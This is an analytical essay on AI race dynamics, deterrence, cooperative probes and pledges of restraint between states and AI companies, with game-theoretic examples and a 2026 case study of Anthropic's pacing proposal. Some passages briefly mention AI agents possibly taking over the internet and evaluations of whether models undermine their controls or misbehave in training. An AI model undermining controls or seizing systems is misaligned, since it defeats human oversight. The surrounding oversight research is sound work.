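Even if states could observe each other's AI development perfectly, they would still have to decide what counts as crossing a red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that MAD had a clear red line because everybody knows what a nuclear attack is. AI capabilities grow by degrees, so a rival can always take one more small step, as in salami tactics. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt, says in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a workable line would have to be a level of progress that others could detect and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than people.

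Whether a state would really attack is also uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless, particularly while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly. In the example above, evidence that strong would push the chance of a real bid past 50%, and attacking would then make sense even with a loss of 5 from retaliation. The threat would therefore be most believable very late, when there might be little time left to carry it out.

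*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful. It agrees that stability would require each side to see enough of what the other is doing and be able to do enough damage, but it argues that states could improve both abilities. Inspections and shared information would help with the false alarms, but the two governments would still have to agree on the red line, or at least understand it in the same way.

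Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to the critics by comparing MAIM with what they think would happen without it. In their view, no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance, so the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone designs a system around it. Stabilising measures could turn this threat into deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to people who find MAIM too dangerous to discuss, but it is less persuasive against those who think it wouldn't work, because states may be tempted to attack and still be bad at judging when to do it.

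Governments have not gone far towards either version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, describes the lack of a deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. It recommends threatening sanctions and diplomatic consequences against anyone who steals American models or sabotages American AI facilities. That conflicts with MAIM, which depends on both sides remaining vulnerable to sabotage, much as MAD depended on both remaining vulnerable to nuclear attack. If Washington could deter all sabotage of its projects, China would have no credible way to stop an American bid.

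## Testing a rival's willingness to slow down

A government or company that cannot stop a rival's AI project, or does not want to try, can look for signs that the rival would slow down voluntarily by making a cooperative probe. This is a small concession meant partly to find out whether the rival will reciprocate, such as A's two-week delay for safety tests. The rival may exploit the concession, whereas the risk with a hostile probe is that it will resist. The rival also has reason to seem friendlier than it is, while under pressure it would usually want to seem tougher.

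### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for testing a rival's willingness to slow down, called "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction", or GRIT. One side announces a small concession, explains that it wants to reduce tension, and invites the other to respond in kind. It then makes the concession on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing. If the other side reciprocates, the next step can be larger. If the other side takes advantage, the first side resists just enough to undo the gain and then tries again. Throughout, the first side keeps enough weapons to retaliate, so that no single step can ruin it.

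In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and in August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. This looks like an example of Osgood's method, but the Soviets might have signed without the concession, since the three governments had already agreed to hold talks, which Kennedy announced in the same speech.

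### How large the first step should be

Osgood wanted the first steps to be small enough to be safe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used a formal model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) to show why a step can be too small. In the model, each side is either trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy side would rather cooperate than exploit a cooperative partner. The sides meet twice, with the stakes split between the two rounds.

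In the earlier, simplified example of two companies, each would gain 6 if both delayed their next models by 12 weeks, and would lose 4 if it delayed alone. A presser would gain 9 by carrying on while its rival waited, and a matcher would gain nothing. Each company thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is a matcher. A matcher would need that chance to be at least 40% to agree to the full 12 weeks on trust, so it won't agree.

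Suppose the companies split the delay instead. Both can wait for the first few weeks, and they continue only if both have done so. Gains and losses are in proportion to the number of weeks. If the first stage lasts five weeks, a matcher that waits can expect:

0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 4 × 5/12 = 0.25

That is better than nothing, so matchers wait. A presser could copy them for five weeks and press ahead for the other seven, for an expected gain of 0.69. But it would gain 0.94 by pressing ahead at once, so it does that and reveals that it is a presser. Two matchers can then complete the delay without further worry.

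If the first stage lasts only two weeks, a presser gains 1.63 by copying the matchers' wait and 0.38 by pressing ahead at once, so it copies and the matchers learn nothing. If the stage lasts seven weeks, matchers expect a loss and won't start. With these numbers, the first stage has to last between four and a half and six weeks to work. If each company thought there was only a 10% chance that the other was a matcher, no length would work, because matchers would refuse to wait more than two weeks and pressers would copy any wait of up to two and a quarter weeks.

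If B matches A's two-week delay, that is probably too small a concession to show that B is trustworthy. Offering the delay may still be a sensible way for A to begin, since a rival that refuses even a trivial concession gives A some reason not to offer a large one.

### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

A rival can look determined more easily than it can look harmless, and *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives three reasons why.

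A state that is growing stronger may cooperate now only because others can still punish it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. Similarly, a company with too few chips to train a large model loses little by promising to train slowly. A rising state's threats don't have this problem, since a state that is willing to fight today will usually be more willing when it is stronger.

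Friendly states may also hold back from making concessions, because many concessions, such as giving up weapons, would leave them more vulnerable. If they do hold back, a refusal is only weak evidence of hostility. By contrast, a determined state can often show its resolve with a signal that would hurt only a bluffer, such as a public vow it means to keep.

Finally, the observer may not know why a rival made a concession. A company that postpones a model might care about safety, or it might have found a bug or run short of money. A hostile state will encourage the flattering explanation for its own concessions. By contrast, a state in a dispute over one particular thing gains by making clear that it cares about that thing most.

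Yoder also argues that a state has reason to reassure a rival only if the rival could protect itself in a way that hurts the state. Even then, the greediest states may not try, because they would rather take what they want immediately. A prober therefore can't assume that the most dangerous rival will offer the most convincing assurances.

### What a pledge of restraint has to cost

*Demonstrating Restraint* applies this problem to a state that is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. In the model, the leading state may pledge not to use its lead to override its rival's sovereignty. The rival then decides whether to attack before the lead arrives. If it waits, the leading state gains its lead and either keeps the pledge or breaks it. The leading state may be restrained or aggressive, and only an aggressive one gains by breaking the pledge.

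Suppose that each side would lose 5 in a war, and that an aggressive state would gain 20 from dominance but lose 3 in reputation if it broke the pledge. Such a state would make the pledge, wait for its lead, then break its word for a net gain of 17. That is much better than the war it might face if it refused to pledge. The rival can work this out, so the pledge doesn't reassure it.

Only a penalty of at least 20 would restrain an aggressive state. Both types would then make the pledge and keep it, so the rival would be safe but still wouldn't know which type it faced (a pooling equilibrium). A pledge can therefore work by changing a state's incentives without revealing its type. A prober that sees good behaviour under such a pledge has learned that the penalty is large enough, and should expect the behaviour to last only as long as the penalty does.

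In this model, a state cannot show that it is restrained by spending money in advance. An aggressive state would pay up to 25 to be left alone, because it would gain 20 from dominance and avoid a war costing 5. A restrained state would pay no more than 5, the cost of the war, so any payment large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one.

The types can behave differently if an aggressive state thinks leaving its lead unused would be worse than war, perhaps because its rival would catch up. A penalty of 25 or more would then make the aggressive state prefer immediate war to the pledge. The rival would learn which type it faced, but only as the war began.

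Two further difficulties make a large enough penalty hard to arrange. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls one the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look small to a state that powerful AI has made far richer, and a state that no longer needs other countries may not care what they think of it. The other is the type-shift problem, which is that a restrained government may become aggressive or lose office to an aggressive one. Suppose that domination would cost the rival 50. If the penalty is too small to hold back an aggressive government, the rival will wait only if:

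chance of a change ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of being dominated = 5 ÷ 50 = 10%

Both difficulties ease if the rival is unsure about the future. It may doubt that AI can give anyone a decisive lead, that America would be the first to gain one, or that America would abuse it. If it puts the chances at 50%, 50% and 20%, the chance of domination is 5%. Its expected loss from waiting is then 2.5, half of what it would lose in a war, so it waits even without a pledge. If it were certain that AI would give someone a decisive lead and that America would gain it first, its expected loss would be 10. To prevent an attack, America would then have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance of abuse from 20% to 10% or less.

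America could also combine several weaker measures. One of the more speculative is to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize them if America broke its word. With an ordinary deposit, a state could wait to get it back before breaking its word, and this arrangement would avoid that weakness. But losing the chips might matter little compared with gaining dominance, and a powerful America might take them back by force. Some measures could also alarm the rival. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that such weapons were close.

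### Anthropic's offer and the answers to it

A company made a public offer of this kind on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's first reason was that AI had begun to advance much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the break-in at Hugging Face suggested a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months.

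Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. It did not promise to slow down alone, and Amodei wrote that pacing progress did not mean halting training.

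The pledge resembles one of Osgood's first steps, since Anthropic made it publicly and unilaterally and invited others to match it. It was less clearly a probe. Anthropic was considering a larger step, a coordinated slowdown, and its rivals' answers would affect whether one was possible. But the company had other reasons to want evaluators, and no public evidence shows that it was waiting for those answers before deciding.

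Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that a slower pace was needed, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The next day Altman added that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which bars agreements that restrict competition.

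Altman's answer was more informative than Musk's because it included a promise, and outsiders could later check whether OpenAI had kept it. Musk's three words committed SpaceXAI to nothing. He also had a commercial reason to be agreeable, since Anthropic is a major customer for SpaceXAI's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

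Even so, a company with no intention of slowing down might have given the same answers. The American public and Congress were alarmed about AI that week. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had also asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support tools for slowing automated AI research, noting that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. An executive who openly refused Amodei's offer could have expected trouble with staff, whatever the company planned.

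OpenAI had already delayed its own work, which was a greater sacrifice than just agreeing to slow down. In August it said it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and it paused training for a little more than two weeks. After Amodei's essay, The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. This was good evidence that OpenAI would accept a delay for its own safety reasons, but weaker evidence that it would accept one because a rival had done so, since the pause came before Anthropic's offer.

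### The sceptics

Several people doubted Amodei's motives, including the technology investor David Sacks. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, wrote that the essay was an argument for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

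The timing weakens the essay as evidence. A leading company might call for a slowdown because it fears an accident or because it wants to stay in front, and it is hard to tell which, as Yoder would recognise. If a purely commercial leader were nearly as likely to write such an essay as one that feared an accident, a rival should not change its opinion of Anthropic much after reading it.

Giving evaluators access was a better test, since it could expose trade secrets and embarrassing failures. But a company confident of good results might welcome evaluators for the publicity. Even bad safety news might not put off investors if it showed that the company's AI was improving unusually fast.

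### What the companies did next

Reuters found in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access.

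OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes separate tasks for four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

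The terms that two of the evaluators accepted show how far the programmes differ:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Company computers, office space and internal systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; OpenAI must approve employees in advance or hear about the contact first |
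| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm anything Apollo knows only from employees |
| Right to object | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how the limits affect its conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards existed for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

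Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that signed the accord, including Anthropic, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If the accord would have led OpenAI to bring in evaluators anyway, the programme is weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to a rival's concession.

A company might offer narrow access because it is reluctant and wants to satisfy its critics, or because it is willing but fears leaks. OpenAI's actions when Apollo's four months end, in about March 2027, should help to show which reason applies. If OpenAI then widens the access, it will be following Osgood's pattern of taking larger steps after small ones.

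### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the programme, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute about contact with outsiders. The Associated Press reported in October that, according to Korbak, the company had objected to how they had communicated with METR. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of them had set their messages to disappear.

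OpenAI says an internal investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss anyone for raising safety concerns. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. The dismissed researchers dispute this account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had spent their last months at OpenAI pressing for more cooperation on safety, and had warned colleagues about new designs that could make models harder to understand. They feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to shut out independent oversight.

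A rival can't conclude much from this without knowing what the researchers shared. A company might have fired them to hide safety problems or to protect a valuable design. Anthropic also keeps its model architecture from METR. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests that the company did not want to shut evaluators out altogether. But employees who had watched three colleagues lose their jobs might be less frank with evaluators.

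### A slowdown that did not slow much

Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. These releases are only weak evidence that the companies were insincere, since Amodei had proposed slowing progress rather than stopping it.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is more awkward for the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October, the last of them in September or October. These models accounted for much of the speed-up. A developer that delays public releases but uses its new models for research may therefore be slowing down much less than it appears.

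Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed that METR's study began well before the pledge and was separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also defended removing evidence from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done this. A rival could therefore see both the unflattering conclusion and that some of the evidence was missing.

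The law may also have discouraged a joint slowdown. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Such a suit makes cooperative probes harder to interpret, because a rival that responds with public support for slowing down risks being sued. An executive's silence about a rival's concession may now reflect legal advice rather than unwillingness to slow down.

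Companies can still respond to each other through separate disclosures. Anthropic released its pretraining losses soon after OpenAI released its own, and neither disclosure slowed the company that made it. This may be the clearest example in this period of one company matching another's concession, though Anthropic may have been planning to publish anyway.

### Promises that depend on a rival

A company can reduce the need for probes by announcing how it will respond to what others do. In April 2025 OpenAI included such a rule in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Rivals could read this as a warning that if they are careless,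 others might become careless too.

A promise can also work in the other direction. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and that a failed test should lead several of them to pause. It describes four versions:

- a voluntary pause that relies on public pressure
- an agreement among developers to pause under certain conditions
- a single auditor that tests several developers' models, all of whom pause if any model fails
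- a legal duty to run the tests and pause if they reveal dangerous capabilities.

In the example of the 12-week delay, a company that waits alone loses 4. A binding agreement to wait only if the other company waits would remove that risk. Pressers might sign it too, if they preferred a joint delay to none. The companies could then cooperate without learning each other's types, as they could with a pledge that carries a large enough penalty.

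However, someone has to decide when the condition has been met, and Anthropic and METR disagreed about this in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, judging that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

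If METR could disagree with Anthropic after months of access to its data, a rival would find it even harder to judge whether a threshold had been crossed. The rival might see Anthropic carry on and conclude that the promise was empty, even though Anthropic believed its condition had not been met. Rivals also have reason to doubt the promise because Anthropic earlier dropped its pledge to pause, and a company can usually change conditions it sets for itself.

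### Trump and Xi

Amodei's third step would require governments to cooperate. In September, Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, which were much smaller steps and did not include a slowdown. Earlier that month, Trump had called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The Indian Express lists Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those who disagreed with Amodei's call.

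Creating the channel required very little of either government, so a government with no interest in cooperating could have agreed to it too. Using it would be stronger evidence of willingness to cooperate, because a government that reports an accident admits a failure, discloses something about its systems, and trusts the other side not to exploit the report. Washington could therefore try a cooperative probe by reporting a minor accident of its own and seeing whether Beijing ever did the same.

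Suppose a cooperative government would report 60% of its minor accidents and an uncooperative one 10%. A report would be six times as likely from the cooperative government. But if there was only an even chance that China had an accident to report in a given year, silence would be 70% likely from a cooperative government and 95% likely from an uncooperative one. A report should therefore encourage Washington, while silence should discourage it only slightly. Washington would also have to allow for the possibility that a Chinese company had hidden an accident from Beijing.

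By November Trump sounded a little more open to limits. Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails, provided they didn't leave America far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two statements don't strictly conflict, but a Chinese official trying to work out America's position would have reason to wait for a firmer statement.

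The trade truce is a more substantial example of reciprocity. Each government extended it in November, giving up some leverage for two months while keeping the ability to take it back. Osgood might have approved of this method, but the truce concerns rare earths and company ownership, so it provides little evidence of whether either side would train AI more slowly.

Chinese officials may also have seen Anthropic's proposals as a mixed signal. Berkowitz reports that on the day Amodei published his essay, the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called on the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. An American might see a slowdown and a chip ban as parts of one safety plan, but a Chinese official could reasonably see them as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

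### Pausing from behind

Trump's condition about China suggests that the side that is behind could pause first. The leader may be hurrying because it fears that a pause would let its rival catch up. If the rival paused first, the leader could pause for longer with less risk of being caught.

Suppose America is seven months ahead of China in AI and wants to stay at least four months ahead. If China keeps going, America can pause for three months. If China also stops for three months, in a way that America can check, America can pause for six.

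China would also learn from how the United States responded to a pause. If American leaders are hurrying only because of China, they should slow down too. If they carry on as before, China has good reason to think that they want a decisive lead or that competition among American companies is driving the race.

A pause might set China back less than it seems. Chinese developers close part of the gap with America by learning from American models, and they could still do so after a pause. But the pause would be dangerous if America used it to get so far ahead that China could never catch up. China would have to weigh that risk, as the rival in *Demonstrating Restraint* would.

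A pause by the side that is behind may also fail to convince the leader that its rival is willing to slow down. Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so Washington could suspect that a company had stopped training because it had no choice. China could respond by letting American inspectors see that it had left idle some chips its companies clearly wanted to use, though inspections could expose secrets and miss hidden computers.

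The same idea works less well for a company in third or fourth place. The leader sets its pace by its nearest rival, so a pause by a company further back gives it little extra room to slow down. In late 2026, the nearest rival of each leading American company was another American company. A Chinese pause would weaken Washington's main argument against slowing down, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to worry about each other.

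## How learning about a rival changes the race

Successfully probing a rival tells a company more about it, but may not make the race safer. If company A learns that company B is only weeks behind, it may cancel three months of planned safety tests, whereas if B is a year behind, A may feel able to take longer over them. Researchers have modelled this choice in several ways, with different results about when knowledge helps.

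### Speed against safety

In most of these models, a developer can get ahead by taking less care, because staff and computing power used to test an AI system can't also be used to make it more capable. A developer that skips the tests keeps the advantage of arriving early, while everyone shares the harm if its system goes wrong. Each developer therefore has reason to take less care than all of them would like.

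*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives an example from the Second World War. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later work showed that his calculations were flawed, but some physicists were still worried when the United States tested the first bomb in 1945. The Americans went ahead partly because they feared that Germany was building one too.

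Making a technology safer can tempt rivals to use more dangerous versions of it. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, two states can each use the most powerful version of a technology before they fully understand it. If each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both can hold back. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use it. Lowering the chance of disaster per use from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

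### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the trade-off into a simple model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between zero and some maximum, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Then:

score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI works. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care which team succeeds.

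Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They thought the first case, in which a team doesn't know even its own capability, was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose there are two companies, A and B, with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. A's capability is 1.2, and neither company knows the other's. In equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability, so B's score is half its capability too. A's chance of winning is then 1.2 minus its safety level, and its expected payoff is:

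safety × (1.2 − safety)

This is highest at a safety level of 0.6, where it is 0.36. At 0.5 or 0.7 it would be 0.35.

Suppose both companies learn each other's capabilities, and B's is 1.1. If A kept its safety at 0.6, it would score 0.6, and B could beat it with a safety level of 0.49. A would have to cut its safety, and B could then cut its own further. The cuts stop only when A's safety has fallen to 0.1. A then scores 1.1, which B can't beat even with no precautions. A wins, but with a 90% chance of disaster, compared with 40% when it knew less.

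If B's capability is 0.1 instead, it can score no more than 0.1. A can take every precaution and still win with 0.2, so the chance of disaster falls from 40% to zero. When everyone's capability is known, the general rule for the leading team is:

leader's safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

In this example, A therefore takes more care than before if it learns that the gap is above 0.6, and less if it learns that the gap is below 0.6. The two effects would cancel out on average if safety could rise without limit. But safety can't go above 1, so a gap of 1.1 makes A no more careful than a gap of 1, and revealing the gap does more harm than good.

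The same equations give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In the last row, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own. A team that gets half the benefit of its rival's success has less reason to gamble once it sees that it is behind.

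Armstrong and colleagues explain why shared knowledge is usually more dangerous. When teams know only their own capabilities, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. But when capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes large risks if the second team is close.

### When luck decides the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. They model two states that choose their safety levels under the same three conditions. Both states know the range of possible capabilities and how hostile they are to each other. The chance that a state wins is:

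chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in score))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

A decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety is more likely to change who wins. As in the earlier model, learning their own capabilities never makes states safer. Whether it is safer for them to know each other's as well depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44. Public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was above 6, and safer when it was below.

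When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close races. If luck matters more, a small cut in safety gains little even in a close race, so both states quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks. Luck also gives it a better chance of winning with an unsafe system.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy does not always make a decisive race safer. If the higher score always wins, the chance of disaster is 49% with either private or public knowledge, given the same enmity and maximum capability.

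It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while researchers are searching for a method that works, and high once they are improving an existing technology. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about language models could lead states to take needless risks, since experts thought human-level AI was still decades away. AI's progress since then makes it harder to treat this as an early-stage race, but OpenAI still can't predict which abilities its next models will have, so luck still plays a part.

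### Distant laggards and close ones

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models the race as a series of rounds in which two states decide whether to pay for research. The research may produce a useful discovery or an accident that harms both states. The race ends when one of them reaches transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the contest completely. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries that will take.

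If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard gives up once it is so far behind that its small chance of winning the final prize doesn't justify the cost of research. A closer laggard keeps going. So a leader may be able to discourage a distant laggard, but not a close one, by showing how far ahead it is.

However, if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, even a developer that is far behind and has almost no chance of winning will keep going. This seems closer to today's AI industry, where companies earn billions from models that are not transformative, and dozens of Chinese developers continue despite trailing by months.

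The leader might then offer to share some of its older technology if the laggard stops its own research. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, this bargain works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard refuses because it still has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it refuses to share because the laggard is no longer enough of a threat. Stafford and Trager compare this to the treaty under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. The nuclear powers had reason to offer that help because several other countries were close to being able to build a bomb.

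A probe could end a bargain by showing the leader that it is further ahead than it thought. If the leader believed it was two discoveries ahead and learns that it is three ahead, it may stop sharing, and the laggard may start racing again. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the same news would make the leader more careful. Both effects could occur at once, with fewer accidents at the leader's laboratories and more at the laggard's.

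Stafford and colleagues found another exception in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which each state can use a technology now or wait to understand it better. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, an uneven race can be more dangerous than a level one. They compare the laggard to a runner who is slightly behind near the finish and can win only by cutting a corner. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and a level race is more dangerous.

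### Learning what the rival will do

A probe may reveal a rival's plans as well as its capability. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), focuses on the choice of pace. In the report's model, one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence first, and each either keeps to an ordinary pace or accelerates by giving less attention to risk. If either accelerates, both face the expected harm from a possible catastrophe.

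When both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. Suppose that a country's chance falls to 30% if only its rival accelerates, and that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Ignoring the catastrophe, a country that accelerates alone then gains:

(0.5 − 0.3) × (10 − 2) = 1.6

If the expected loss from catastrophe is 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would do better at the ordinary pace. If the expected loss is 4, the race is a coordination game. Each country prefers the ordinary pace if it expects the other to choose it too, but accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate, because it will then bear the loss from catastrophe either way.

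Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information, but a small extension shows when a probe would be useful. In the coordination game, a country should keep to the ordinary pace if the chance that its rival will do the same is above 1.6/4, or 40%. Evidence that the rival is willing to slow down can therefore change the country's decision, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where the country would accelerate anyway. Two governments that both thought the risk of catastrophe was small could make cooperative probes for years without slowing down.

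In a longer race, countries also benefit from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, and each country must choose one pace and keep to it. If general AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country needs to gain only 0.07 more per round from the ordinary pace than from accelerating alone for restraint to be worthwhile. If the chance is 50%, it needs to gain 0.6 more. Countries that hold back while the breakthrough seems distant may therefore stop doing so as it approaches.

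Two countries can also sustain restraint if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. Each must be able to detect acceleration by the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Stafford and Trager make a similar point in reply to *Racing to the Precipice*, where the race happens only once and nobody can punish a cheat. They also doubt that anyone knows exactly what it would take to win, and without that knowledge a rival's position gives less reason to cut corners.

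### What a probe can set off

In Armstrong and colleagues' public condition, both teams know both capabilities, but a successful probe may inform only one of them. Suppose A, with a capability of 1.2, secretly learns that B's is 1.1. B suspects nothing and still sets its safety at half its capability, so it scores 0.55. A can now win with a safety level just under 0.65, which is slightly higher than the 0.6 it would have chosen without the probe and far higher than the 0.1 it would choose if both teams knew both capabilities.

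Finding a close rival is most likely to speed up both sides when both know how close the race is. A visible probe can easily give them that knowledge. If A launches a strong feature to see whether B can match it, and B does, each has shown the other what it can do.

Secretly learning a rival's capability is more dangerous when the prober is behind. If B's capability is 1.6, B scores 0.8 and would normally win, with a 20% chance of disaster. Once A knows this, A can win instead by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster to 60%.

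A also has a selfish reason to prefer secrecy. Its expected payoff is 0.36 before it knows anything about B. That would rise to 0.68 if A could always learn B's capability without B suspecting, but fall to 0.35 if both companies learned both capabilities. Companies may therefore prefer spying to exchanging information openly, although B would change its own choices if it suspected that A was spying.

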